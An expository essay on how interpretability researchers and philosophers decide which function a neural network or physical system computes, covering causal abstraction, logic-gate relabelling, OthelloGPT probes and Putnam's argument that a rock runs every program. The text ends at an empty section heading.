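# Which function does a neural network compute? Choosing among descriptions in interpretability

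## What it means to say that a network computes a function

An artificial neural network turns input numbers into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to each sum. The intermediate results are called activations. A training procedure usually sets the weights, adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how the trained network produces its outputs, and one branch, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the algorithm inside it.

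Interpretability explanations nearly always contain a claim of the form "this network computes *f*", where *f* might be addition, logical AND or the choice of a grammatical verb. Philosophers who study brains and computers have found such claims less straightforward than they sound, because one system often fits several such descriptions at once. Curtis-Trudel (2022), in *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation*, describes the resulting tension: computational explanation seems to need a single description at a time, yet a physical system that fits any computational description seems to fit many.

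### Functions, algorithms and implementations

In mathematics, a function pairs each input with an output without specifying how to get from one to the other. An algorithm specifies the steps and their intermediate results, and a system implements the algorithm when its parts carry out those steps. The neuroscientist David Marr made this division famous in 1982 as three levels of analysis, which he called computational, algorithmic and implementational. His computational level also includes the problem the system is meant to solve.

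He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it uses a notation, such as decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and a procedure suited to that notation. In decimal, the procedure adds the lowest digits first and carries. At the implementational level, the register may be made of cogs or silicon. A binary machine adds 89 and 12 as 1011001 and 0001100 and gets 1100101, which is 101, the same total as in any other notation.

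We can sort claims about language models in the same way. The claim that a model completes sentences grammatically is about its function. The claim that it finds the subject, determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then selects the matching verb is about its algorithm. The claim that certain neurons encode the subject's number is about its implementation, which here means weights and activations, and almost never the chips the model runs on.

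Marr and Poggio distinguished four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* and thought them nearly independent. He et al. stress that the levels must at least be consistent, and that knowledge of one narrows the options at the others, though many options can remain. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a common motive for looking inside networks is that many algorithms can solve the same task, so success at the task does not show which one the network uses.

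### One function in many systems, many functions in one system

Many different systems can carry out the same function or algorithm, an idea philosophers call multiple realisability. For example, machines made of cogs and machines made of silicon can both add. From the 1960s onwards, Hilary Putnam used this idea to argue that pain cannot be identical with one type of event in the nervous system, since animals with very different nervous systems presumably all feel it. Multiple realisability is convenient for a science of computation, because one theory of addition covers every cash register, mechanical or electronic.

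Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, conclude that the dynamics of a physical system, meaning the way its states follow on one another, do not determine which function it computes, except in special cases. They advise care in describing what a neural system does by simply naming a function. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, define indeterminacy in stronger terms, as a system potentially computing several functions when there is "no fact of the matter" about which of them it is actually computing.

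Knowing the exact map from an artificial network's input numbers to its output numbers is not enough to say that it computes AND, addition or grammar. Most of a brain's workings are hidden, but anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight, and the weights fix this map. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about such a model.

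### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two internal values, h₁ and h₂, and one output score:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

score = h₁ + h₂ − 1

A score above 0 counts as true and any other score as false. If 0 stands for false and 1 for true at the inputs, the network computes AND, because two true inputs give a score of 0.05 and the other three combinations give negative scores. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives score = 0.5x₁ + 0.55x₂ − 1. That formula is indisputable, but an analyst still has to make three choices to get from it to "AND".

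One concerns the encoding, the rule that says which numbers count as which inputs and outputs, together with the range of inputs that the description covers. Suppose that false remains 0 but that a larger number stands for true. The weights stay exactly as they were, and the function changes:

| Number that stands for true | Score: true, true | Score: true, false | Score: false, true | Score: false, false | Function |
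|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.45 | −1 | AND |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | copies the second input |
| 3 | 2.15 | 0.5 | 0.65 | −1 | OR |

An analyst who allows every input value from 0 to 1 finds none of these functions, only a straight line that cuts one corner off the square of possible inputs. Restricting the inputs to 0 and 1 still doesn't settle which function the network computes, because the answer also depends on what the numbers stand for. If 0 stands for true, and both 1 and a positive score stand for false, the same runs that counted as AND now count as OR. Philosophers usually illustrate this reversal with an electrical logic gate. How to group physical states and match them to abstract ones is a distinct problem, which Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir treat as a separate kind of indeterminacy in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*.

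Descriptions also differ in grain, the amount of detail they keep. A description that keeps the exact scores distinguishes "true, false" (−0.5) from "false, true" (−0.45), but one that keeps only the sign of the score does not. For a network that assigns a probability to each of many possible answers, a common coarse description keeps only the top-ranked answer. More detail is not always better. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson gets the colour right but is misleading, since the bird would have pecked at a scarlet target too.

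The last choice is the internal route from input to output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) discusses a network that adds three integers, x + y + z. It might add x and y first and then z, or y and z first and then x. Both orders give the same sum, so inputs and outputs alone can't show which one the network uses.

### Testing a route by swapping internal values

To find out which function a network computes, researchers use interventions, in which they set an internal value, let everything downstream of it run as usual, and watch the output. In a small Boolean network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), the input "false, true" produces an internal value of −0.34 and an output of −1.2, which counts as false. Setting the internal value to 1.34 instead changes the output to 0.48, which counts as true.

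In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a "source" input, copies one internal value, and substitutes it for the corresponding value while the same network processes a "base" input. In the adding network, if the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 10, 0, 0, copying x + y should give 10 + 3 = 13, while copying y + z should give 1 + 0 = 1. The swap therefore distinguishes two routes that produce the same output on every ordinary input. It is also stronger evidence than finding that a quantity can be read off the activations, since, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* points out, a readable quantity may play no causal role in the network's behaviour.

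The AND network gives a less tidy result, because a swap can contradict the natural hypothesis that h₁ carries the first input, h₂ carries the second, and the output step combines them. If we swap h₁ from the source "true, false" into the base "false, true", the hypothesis implies that the output step receives two true values and should output true. In fact h₁ contributes 0.45 and h₂ contributes 0.5, so the score is −0.05 and the output is false. Each internal value contains a small leak of 0.05 from the other input. In ordinary running, those two leaks lift the score for two true inputs above zero, but a swap can remove them.

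Four possible inputs give sixteen ordered pairs of base and source, and swapping each of two internal values makes 32 tests. The network fails six. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which network and algorithm agree, is 26 out of 32, or 81.25%, even though its ordinary outputs are all correct. Geiger and colleagues then applied a single training update aimed at one of the failed swaps. IIA rose to 100%, and the network still computed AND on all four inputs. So two networks can compute the same function while only one of them follows the proposed algorithm.

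An IIA score depends partly on the analyst's choices. *PLOT* (2026) defines the measure using a task-dependent standard of agreement, so the grain directly affects the score. The score also depends on which swaps are tested, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the underlying theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. The choice of what to swap matters too. In the original AND network, two weighted combinations of h₁ and h₂ recover x₁ and x₂ exactly. When the analyst swaps those combinations, all 32 tests succeed without retraining, although the same network fails when h₁ and h₂ themselves are swapped. Researchers disagree about how much freedom to allow in reading the internal values, because with enough of it almost any network can match any algorithm.

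The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's values can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to show a perfect case. It determines whether two pairs of shapes stand in the same relation, meaning that both pairs are alike or both are unlike. The algorithm computes whether the shapes in each pair are alike, then checks whether the two results are the same. For the input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the answer is false. Replacing the first pair's result with the one from (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) changes the answer to true, because both pairs now count as unlike. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, and the network matched the algorithm on every swap among them.

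Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this algorithm with a second one that has the same inputs and outputs. The second also has an internal value for the first pair, but another of its internal values depends on all four inputs and already holds the final answer, which the output copies. Reversing the first-pair value changes the answer in the first algorithm but not in the second. Most people would deny that the second runs the first. Yet an analyst who may replace several of the second algorithm's mechanisms at once can reproduce in it every intervention on the first. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted mappings, and they attribute people's reluctance to say that the second runs the first to a sense of what makes a good explanation. That seems right, though it makes an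 implementation claim depend largely on which class is chosen.

Researchers studying a large network usually begin with one part of it. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph (the diagram of which values feed into which) that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to search. Researchers can divide the network into components and ask what each does, or start from a concept and look for components that correspond to it. Finding a circuit shows which part of the network produces the behaviour, but several algorithms may remain candidates for what that part does.

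### Which descriptions conflict

Two descriptions of a network are compatible when one follows from the other by leaving out detail. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It computes x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, replaces whichever is negative with zero, adds x₁ + x₂, and halves the total. For 3 and 5, that is (0 + 2 + 8)/2 = 5. The network can also be described as checking which number is larger and selecting it. This second description follows from the first if one ignores x₁ + x₂, merges the two differences into one variable, and keeps only which of them is positive. There is no need to choose between the two descriptions, just as a biologist need not choose between describing a neuron's firing and describing the opening of its ion channels. AND for inputs of 0 and 1 and OR for inputs of 0 and 3 are also compatible, because each describes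 part of the same numerical function.

Two descriptions conflict when they give different answers to the same question at the same level of detail. "This value is x + y" conflicts with "this value is y + z", and AND conflicts with OR as an account of which function the network computes on 0 and 1. In the adding network, an observer who sees only the sums doesn't have enough evidence to settle the conflict, but one well-chosen swap would provide it. No measurement of the network can settle the conflict between AND and OR, because the weights, activations and results of swaps are the same whichever labels the analyst prefers. Something outside the network's dynamics might settle it, such as what the builder intended or what the output controls, but philosophers disagree about whether it does.

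Disagreements about which algorithm a network uses can be harder to classify. If two incompatible algorithms both pass every swap an analyst has run, a further experiment may separate them, or the permitted mappings may be so flexible that no experiment could. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) does not by itself show which is the case.

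## A logic gate that is both an AND gate and an OR gate

An electronic logic gate takes voltages as inputs and produces a voltage as output. Fresco and colleagues describe one with two inputs, in which every voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high. Whether this is an AND gate or an OR gate depends, as it did for the small two-input network, on which range stands for 1:

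| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High is 1, low is 0 | High is 0, low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| | | | **AND** | **OR** |

The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave much the same example in about 1950. Fresco and colleagues call the gate's list of physical inputs and outputs its grounding function, and they call a consistent assignment of symbols to the voltages a labelling. A system is multiply specifiable when two labellings of its grounding function use the same symbols but give logically different functions. They present this as the inverse of multiple realisability. Since neither labelling describes the gate's behaviour better, they conclude that it is indeterminate whether the gate computes AND or OR.

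The gate computes AND or OR only if high means the same thing at the inputs and the output. If high meant 1 at the inputs and 0 at the output, the same gate would compute NAND, the opposite of AND, and the reverse arrangement would give NOR. Engineers rule this out because they connect one gate's output to the next gate's input.

Some functions stay the same when 0 and 1 are swapped in both their inputs and outputs, so a consistent relabelling doesn't give them a second description. NOT is an example, because it still turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 after the swap. Logicians call such functions self-dual, and any circuit built entirely from self-dual parts is self-dual too. But self-dual functions are rare. Only four of the 16 functions of two binary inputs are self-dual, and each of those ignores one of its inputs. With five inputs, the share falls to one in 65,536. Fresco and colleagues use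 this calculation against the suggestion that only small, uninteresting systems are indeterminate. However, the calculation counts every possible function once, and the functions that evolved or engineered systems compute aren't chosen at random, so it mainly shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who thinks larger systems are determinate.

Systems with continuous values have the same problem. A box might output a voltage equal to the sum of its two input voltages, so that 2 and 3 give 5. The box adds if the voltages stand for ordinary numbers, but it multiplies if they are the base-ten logarithms of the numbers they represent. In that case the inputs are 100 and 1,000, and the output is 100,000.

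### A device with three voltages

The philosopher Oron Shagrir devised a circuit in which the difficulty comes from grouping. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, describe a version with a low range (1 to 2 volts), a middle range (3 to 4) and a high range (5 to 6). The output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and middle in every other case. An analyst who wants a two-valued description has to put the middle range with one of its neighbours:

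| Inputs, in either order | Output | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| | | **AND** | **OR** |

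High counts as 1 and low as 0 in both columns, so the columns differ only in the middle range. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf use "abstract indeterminacy" for uncertainty about how to group physical states, and "interpretative indeterminacy" for uncertainty about which value each group stands for. One device can have both, since an analyst who has grouped the voltages to get AND can still swap 0 and 1 to get OR. The earlier paper by Fresco and colleagues treats both devices as multiply specifiable and leaves open whether they have different kinds of indeterminacy.

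The distinction is useful for anyone explaining a network. In the three-voltage device, AND and OR are both coarser versions of one three-valued function, so they don't conflict. Choosing between them means choosing which physical differences to ignore. An experiment can inform that choice by showing whether anything connected to the output responds differently to low and middle voltages. In the two-voltage gate, both labellings preserve the difference between high and low, so there is no ignored difference for an experiment to detect.

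### The extra step in explaining a neurone

Neuroscientists often say that a cell or a brain region computes a particular function. Fresco and colleagues argue that such explanations need an extra step, because even if the data suggest that a structure computes *f*, it may also fit another function, *g*. The researcher must then either show that *f* has no double, like NOT, or find something outside the structure that favours *f*.

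They illustrate the step with a neurone in the locust's visual system, the lobula giant movement detector, which helps the insect escape from approaching objects. Its firing peaks when the object reaches a certain angular size on the retina. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues investigated whether the neurone adds or multiplies signals about the object's size and speed. Sums did not fit the recorded firing rates, and the evidence favoured multiplication using logarithms. On this account, the incoming branches compress the signals, roughly logarithmically in the simplest description. The compressed signals add up where the branches merge, and the region that starts the cell's electrical spikes approximately exponentiates the total.

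So experiments can decide between addition and multiplication for the neurone as a whole, but both descriptions remain available at the point where the branches merge, as they do for the box that adds voltages. Fresco and colleagues say that the structures before and after this point "tap off" multiplication, and that in another visual task different surroundings might use addition. They also acknowledge a regress, since the surrounding structures may themselves be specified in more than one way. In that case, the best available claim may be a relative one, that the merging point computes one function given that its surroundings compute another.

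Fresco and colleagues' advice extends to artificial systems, and it suits a circuit that a researcher has isolated from a larger network. The weights before and after the circuit can show how the rest of the network uses its output, which an input-output table for the circuit alone can't show. Fresco and colleagues reject the compromise of saying "this part computes AND or OR" because it would end the search too early. But that compromise is enough to predict what the isolated gate will do, as is the plainer statement that the output is high only when both inputs are high. Searching further adds knowledge of the gate's surroundings.

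Fresco and colleagues suggest that brains might benefit from indeterminacy. Neuroscientists have proposed that one brain structure can serve several purposes, depending on which areas it interacts with. Under Fresco and colleagues' Massive Multiple Specifiability Hypothesis, different surroundings might use different computations by the same structure, either in turn or at once, which would help explain the brain's plasticity. They call the hypothesis speculative and offer no empirical evidence for it. Similarly, if we attach inverters, which exchange high and low, to both inputs and the output of the gate in the first table, the whole circuit gives a high output when either input is high, although the gate itself hasn't changed. A more modest interpretation of this example is that the flexibility comes from the added wiring, whatever we call the gate.

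### What might settle the function

Philosophers who want a definite answer have looked for it in the system's content, its mechanism, its physical properties, its biological function and the purposes of the person describing it.

Shagrir and Mark Sprevak appeal to semantic content, or what a system's physical states represent. In one version of the three-voltage example, the circuit controls a robotic arm. A low output moves the arm by up to 45 degrees, a middle output by 45 to 90 degrees, and a high output by more than 90. The circuit computes AND if the middle output represents "no movement" and OR if it represents "movement".

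Appealing to content helps less with the two-voltage gate. Suppose that each input comes from a door sensor and that high voltage means the door is shut. A high output then means that both doors are shut, and a low output means that at least one is open. We can describe this as AND applied to "this door is shut" or as OR applied to "this door is open", and both descriptions are consistent with everything the voltages represent. To choose between them, we would need a further fact about which state of a door counts as "true". Fresco and colleagues raise a more general problem. An appeal to content presupposes a theory of representation, and philosophers still disagree about what representation is. Interpretability researchers also face a practical problem, because what an activation represents is often what they are trying to find out.

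Gualtiero Piccinini considers the mechanism and its immediate context, including the sensors that supply its inputs and the effectors that carry out its outputs. He calls relabelling a "purely observer-dependent maneuver" that doesn't alter how a system works, so he doesn't see the two-voltage gate as a problem. He thinks the real problem is how to group physical states, and he answers that systems usually perform their maximal task, which uses all their functionally distinct inputs and outputs. For Shagrir's circuit, that task is the three-valued function.

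Fresco, Artiga and Wolf object that the robotic arm doesn't settle which function the circuit computes, because its movements are physically identical whether we describe the circuit as computing AND, OR or the three-valued function. They also doubt that systems always perform their maximal task. A computer's arithmetic unit, for example, typically has more inputs than it needs to select among its operations. Piccinini's view of relabelling still seems right for a gate considered on its own, but "AND" then means no more than "high only when both inputs are high".

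The philosopher Joe Dewhurst identifies a computation by narrow physical properties alone, such as the specific input and output voltages, so he doesn't have to choose between AND and OR. Fresco and colleagues reply that, on this view, an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would compute different functions, as would two electrical AND gates, one operating between 0 and 10 volts and the other between 50 and 100. One engineer's AND gate would also compute the same function as another engineer's OR gate if the two were physically alike.

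Dewhurst could reasonably accept the last of these consequences, since the first table already suggests it. Separating electrical from hydraulic gates is harder to accept, because it gives up the convenience of multiple realisability. A similarly strict standard would be awkward for neural networks. If we double one internal value and halve the weights that act on it, the network's outputs stay the same, but it would count as performing a different computation if the exact internal numbers had to match.

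Fresco, Artiga and Wolf propose using biological function, meaning an effect that natural selection has favoured, to decide what a system computes when narrower facts leave that open. They imagine plankton with two light receptors that behave like Shagrir's circuit. The animal drifts in darkness, swims upwards when both receptors get bright light, and moves sideways under every other combination. When it is searching for food near the surface, what matters is whether it swims upwards, so its visual system computes AND. When it is getting away from competitors, what matters is whether it moves at all, so the same system computes OR.

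This proposal makes computation surprisingly dependent on context. If half the plankton moved to an environment where nothing in the animal used the visual system's output any longer, the proposal implies that their visual systems would stop computing, even though their physical structure would be unchanged. The proposal also addresses only how to group the light levels. Exchanging 0 and 1 after grouping still turns AND into OR, a problem that Fresco, Artiga and Wolf deliberately set aside.

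The designer's intention plays a similar role for artefacts. Daniel Dennett pointed out in 1978 that a designer's choice even determines which physical disturbances count as inputs to a machine and which as interference. He also noted that a brain has no designer to ask. Trained networks fall between designed machines and brains. Developers choose the inputs, the outputs and the training objective, but training produces the internal values, so those values may have no intended interpretation.

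The describer's interests could also decide. A technician testing the gate needs only the voltages, while a programmer who treats high voltage as 1 throughout a machine has good reason to call it an AND gate. Fresco and colleagues doubt that observers are essential. If brains literally compute, mechanisms in the locust could have been using one function or another for millennia before anyone labelled them. They also insist that a grounding function is a scientific hypothesis, not something the describer can choose freely. If it were a free choice, every system would compute every function, much as Putnam argued that a rock runs every program.

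Choosing a description to suit the describer's interests seems harmless for the two-voltage gate, because no prediction depends on the names. It is riskier for the three-voltage device, because the rest of a machine may respond to a difference that the describer prefers to ignore.

### Relabelling the discs in an Othello network

Changing the labels has had measurable consequences in research on a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network used for most language models, to predict legal moves. The training data were 20 million games of random legal play, written only as sequences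 of squares such as D3 and E3, with no mention of a board or colours.

The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a network whose training data left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Researchers still use the network, known as OthelloGPT, as a test case. One example is *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which gives the network's size as 25.3 million parameters.

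Li and colleagues trained probes to find out whether the activations contained the state of the board. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations and predicts some property, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with one additional layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%.

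Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the more powerful probe's output changed for one square. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. On that board, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. They concluded that the network had an internal representation of the board and that this representation appeared to be essentially nonlinear.

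Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same trained network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, above the 98.7% that a nonlinear probe achieved with black and white labels. Editing the board also became simpler. To change a disc's owner, they added the probe's direction for the new state to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

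The accuracy jumps because a disc's colour depends on a combination of two facts: whether the disc belongs to the player about to move, and whether that player is Black or White. The player's own discs are black when Black is about to move and white when White is. No weighted sum of the two facts gives the colour, but a probe with an extra layer can combine them. About half the squares are empty on average, so a linear probe that identified every empty square but did no better than chance on the colour of the discs would score about 75%, which is what the linear probes scored.

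A high probe score is not conclusive by itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every score with a floor, which is the score a probe could get from simple information in the input. Garg applies this test to four well-known claims from probing studies, including that a model represents the Othello board, and finds that some hold while the input text largely explains others. A list of Othello moves shows where the players have placed discs, even before one works out which discs have turned over, so part of a high score could come from the moves themselves. The edits are therefore important, because they show that the network uses what the probe reads.

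The relabelling nevertheless revealed something about the network. In the two-voltage gate, the exchange of labels is the same on every run, so no measurement can support one choice over the other. In Othello, the exchange depends on whose turn it is, so the two labellings sort positions differently and a linear probe can do better with one than with the other. If we tested only positions in which Black is about to move, the labellings would differ only in name and the probe would do equally well with both. Nanda and colleagues also found supporting evidence in attention heads, the components that move information between places in the sequence. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

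Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board layout without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it less likely that the layout is an artefact of the labels used to train a probe.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the model represents the board more than once. The researchers trained a linear probe to 99.4% accuracy, removed the part of the activations along the probe's directions, and trained the probe again. Accuracy fell to 33%, which they treat as chance and as confirmation that the representation is unique. The drop is good evidence against a second linear copy of the board, but about half the squares are empty, so 33% is chance only if the three possible states of a square count equally. Even a single copy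 may have several correct descriptions.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) give an example in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. An ordinary linear probe of the board has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. They instead trained a probe that learns one vector for each square, one for each state, and a way of combining them. Another version further divides the squares into rows and columns. Both achieved about 99% accuracy, and edits based on any of the three descriptions left almost no errors in the predicted moves. The ordinary probe's directions can also be recovered almost exactly from a full-sized version of the square-and-state probe. The descriptions are compatible, but the structured ones use fewer parameters and show what the 192 directions have in common.

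The result also reflects choices by the researchers, such as their preference for linear probes. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and contains a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". A nonlinear probe could still read black and white from OthelloGPT with 98.7% accuracy. The case for own and opponent's therefore depends on treating simple readability, and the simple edits it allows, as signs of how the network works.

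The game's symmetry gives a further reason to prefer the new labels. If we exchange black and white everywhere, including in the starting position, and let White move first, the rules produce the same sequences of squares. Therefore, nothing in the training data or the trained network could make a direction stand for black rather than white. The labels "own" and "opponent's" stay the same under this exchange, much as NOT remains NOT when 0 and 1 are exchanged.

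Even with the better labels, the board may be only part of the explanation. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Editing the board still changed the predictions in late positions, and reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may contain several circuits for choosing moves, including simpler ones that work near the end of the game without the full board.

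## Putnam's argument that a rock runs every program

The two-voltage gate fits two descriptions, AND and OR. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock fits the description of every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton has a finite list of states and a rule that specifies which state follows each one. Any program that runs without further input on a computer with limited memory fits this definition if we treat the whole contents of the memory as a single state.

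Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, implements every such automaton. He was arguing against computational functionalism, a theory of mind he had proposed in 1967. According to the theory, anything that implements the right automaton has a mind. So if a rock implements every automaton, the theory implies that the rock has a mind.

### Seven minutes of a rock's history

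The philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). In this reconstruction, Putnam starts by assuming that an ordinary object's maximal state, its complete physical condition at one moment, never repeats, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the object.

We can divide a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages. Let s1 be the set of maximal states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Since no maximal state recurs, the sets don't overlap.

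Now choose an automaton. Putnam's example alternates between two states, so it produces the sequence ABABABA. Define A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6". With these definitions, the rock is in A for the first minute, in B for the second, and so on, exactly as the automaton requires. An automaton that cycles through three states, C, D and E, only needs a different grouping of the same stages:

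| Stage of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state automaton | C | D | E | C | D | E | C |

Chalmers points out that the meaning of A does not change from minute to minute. The times only pick out the physical states, and A is a fixed set of those states. Putnam also wanted A to cause B. He argued that someone who knew the laws of nature, the rock's exact state and every later outside influence on it could work out that B would follow.

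Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), separates two premises. The first is that we can match the states of any physical object to those of any automaton so that the transitions correspond. The second is that such a match is enough for implementation, which philosophers call the simple mapping account. Most critics reject the second premise. If it were true, a rock would already implement every algorithm for factorising large numbers, slow or fast, and computer scientists would have little reason to look for better ones.

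Putnam accepted that the proof doesn't extend to automata with inputs and outputs, because an analyst usually can't choose freely what counts as an input or an output. For these he claimed only that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers imagines two machines that print 0 whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. If Putnam is right, the first machine also implements the prime test. This weaker claim is more troubling for anyone trying to explain a network, because it would mean there is no fact about the network's algorithm beyond its inputs and outputs.

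John Searle made a similar argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because the wall contained "some pattern of molecule movements that is isomorphic with the formal structure of Wordstar". Isomorphic means having the same structure. He added that a big enough wall would run any program. Searle concluded that computation is not intrinsic to physical objects and that observers assign it to them.

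Shagrir notes that Searle offered no proof, but Jack Copeland supplied one in 1996. Copeland's proof works if a computer's registers, the small stores that hold the values in use, are allowed to occupy different parts of the wall at different times. Copeland took the result as a reason to reject such a loose definition of implementation, and Searle thought a tighter definition could probably block it.

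### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers replies that an automaton's rule covers more than one run. The rule "A is followed by B" means the system would move to B whenever it was in A, however it got there. Putnam's rock fails this requirement in two ways.

First, the rock's transitions are unreliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither A nor B. Putnam's argument that A causes B relies on information about what reaches the rock during the next minute, and Chalmers objects that A has to lead to B without it.

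Second, the construction leaves out states that the automaton never enters on this run. Suppose the automaton also has states C and D, and would alternate between them if it started in either one. Putnam's grouping assigns no part of the rock's behaviour to C or D. It reproduces only a trace, the record of a single run. Chalmers compares this with a videotape of his life, which could go through the same sequence of states but could not respond if events went differently.

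Putnam had anticipated this kind of objection and answered that claims about what would have happened depend on vague judgements about which possible worlds most resemble ours. Chalmers says that his requirement needs no such judgements, because it covers all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in A, whether or not they resemble the actual one. A law of gravity likewise has to hold at times other than 12:00 to 12:07 today.

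Some philosophers reject the requirement when the subject is consciousness. Tim Maudlin asked in 1989 why disabling a part that stays idle throughout a run should change what the system experiences. Bishop also rejected the requirement in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers. Even if idle parts don't affect experience, they matter to which algorithm a system uses, because an algorithm also specifies what to do in cases that haven't come up.

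However, Chalmers shows that his requirement is still too weak for automata without inputs. Suppose that the system contains a clock, a part that reliably moves through a series of different states whatever happens around it. Suppose that it also contains a dial, a part with as many settings as we need, which stays where someone puts it. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial. The automaton with two alternating pairs, A and B, and C and D, then fits as follows:

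| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

Suppose the dial is at 1. If it had been at 2, the clock would still have advanced, and the system would have moved from C to D. The system therefore satisfies even the transitions it doesn't use. More dial settings allow more starting states, so any system with a dial and a clock that never runs out of new states implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind, because only one path leads on from each state and a clock can follow any single path.

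An automaton's sequence of states branches depending on its inputs, and a clock can't follow the branches because it advances in the same way whatever the input. But Chalmers finds that the problem returns if we add an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Each record in the memory can stand for whichever state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. The machine that only prints 0 therefore implements the prime test once we attach a dial and a device that records its inputs. The recorder does no arithmetic, so whoever decides which record stands for which state has to test for primes.

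Shagrir reports that in 2012 Chalmers added a requirement that the dial and the memory affect the outputs. Chalmers had already seen a difficulty with this requirement in 1996. The genuine prime tester also prints 0 every time, so its calculation doesn't affect its output either.

### Giving each part of the state its own place

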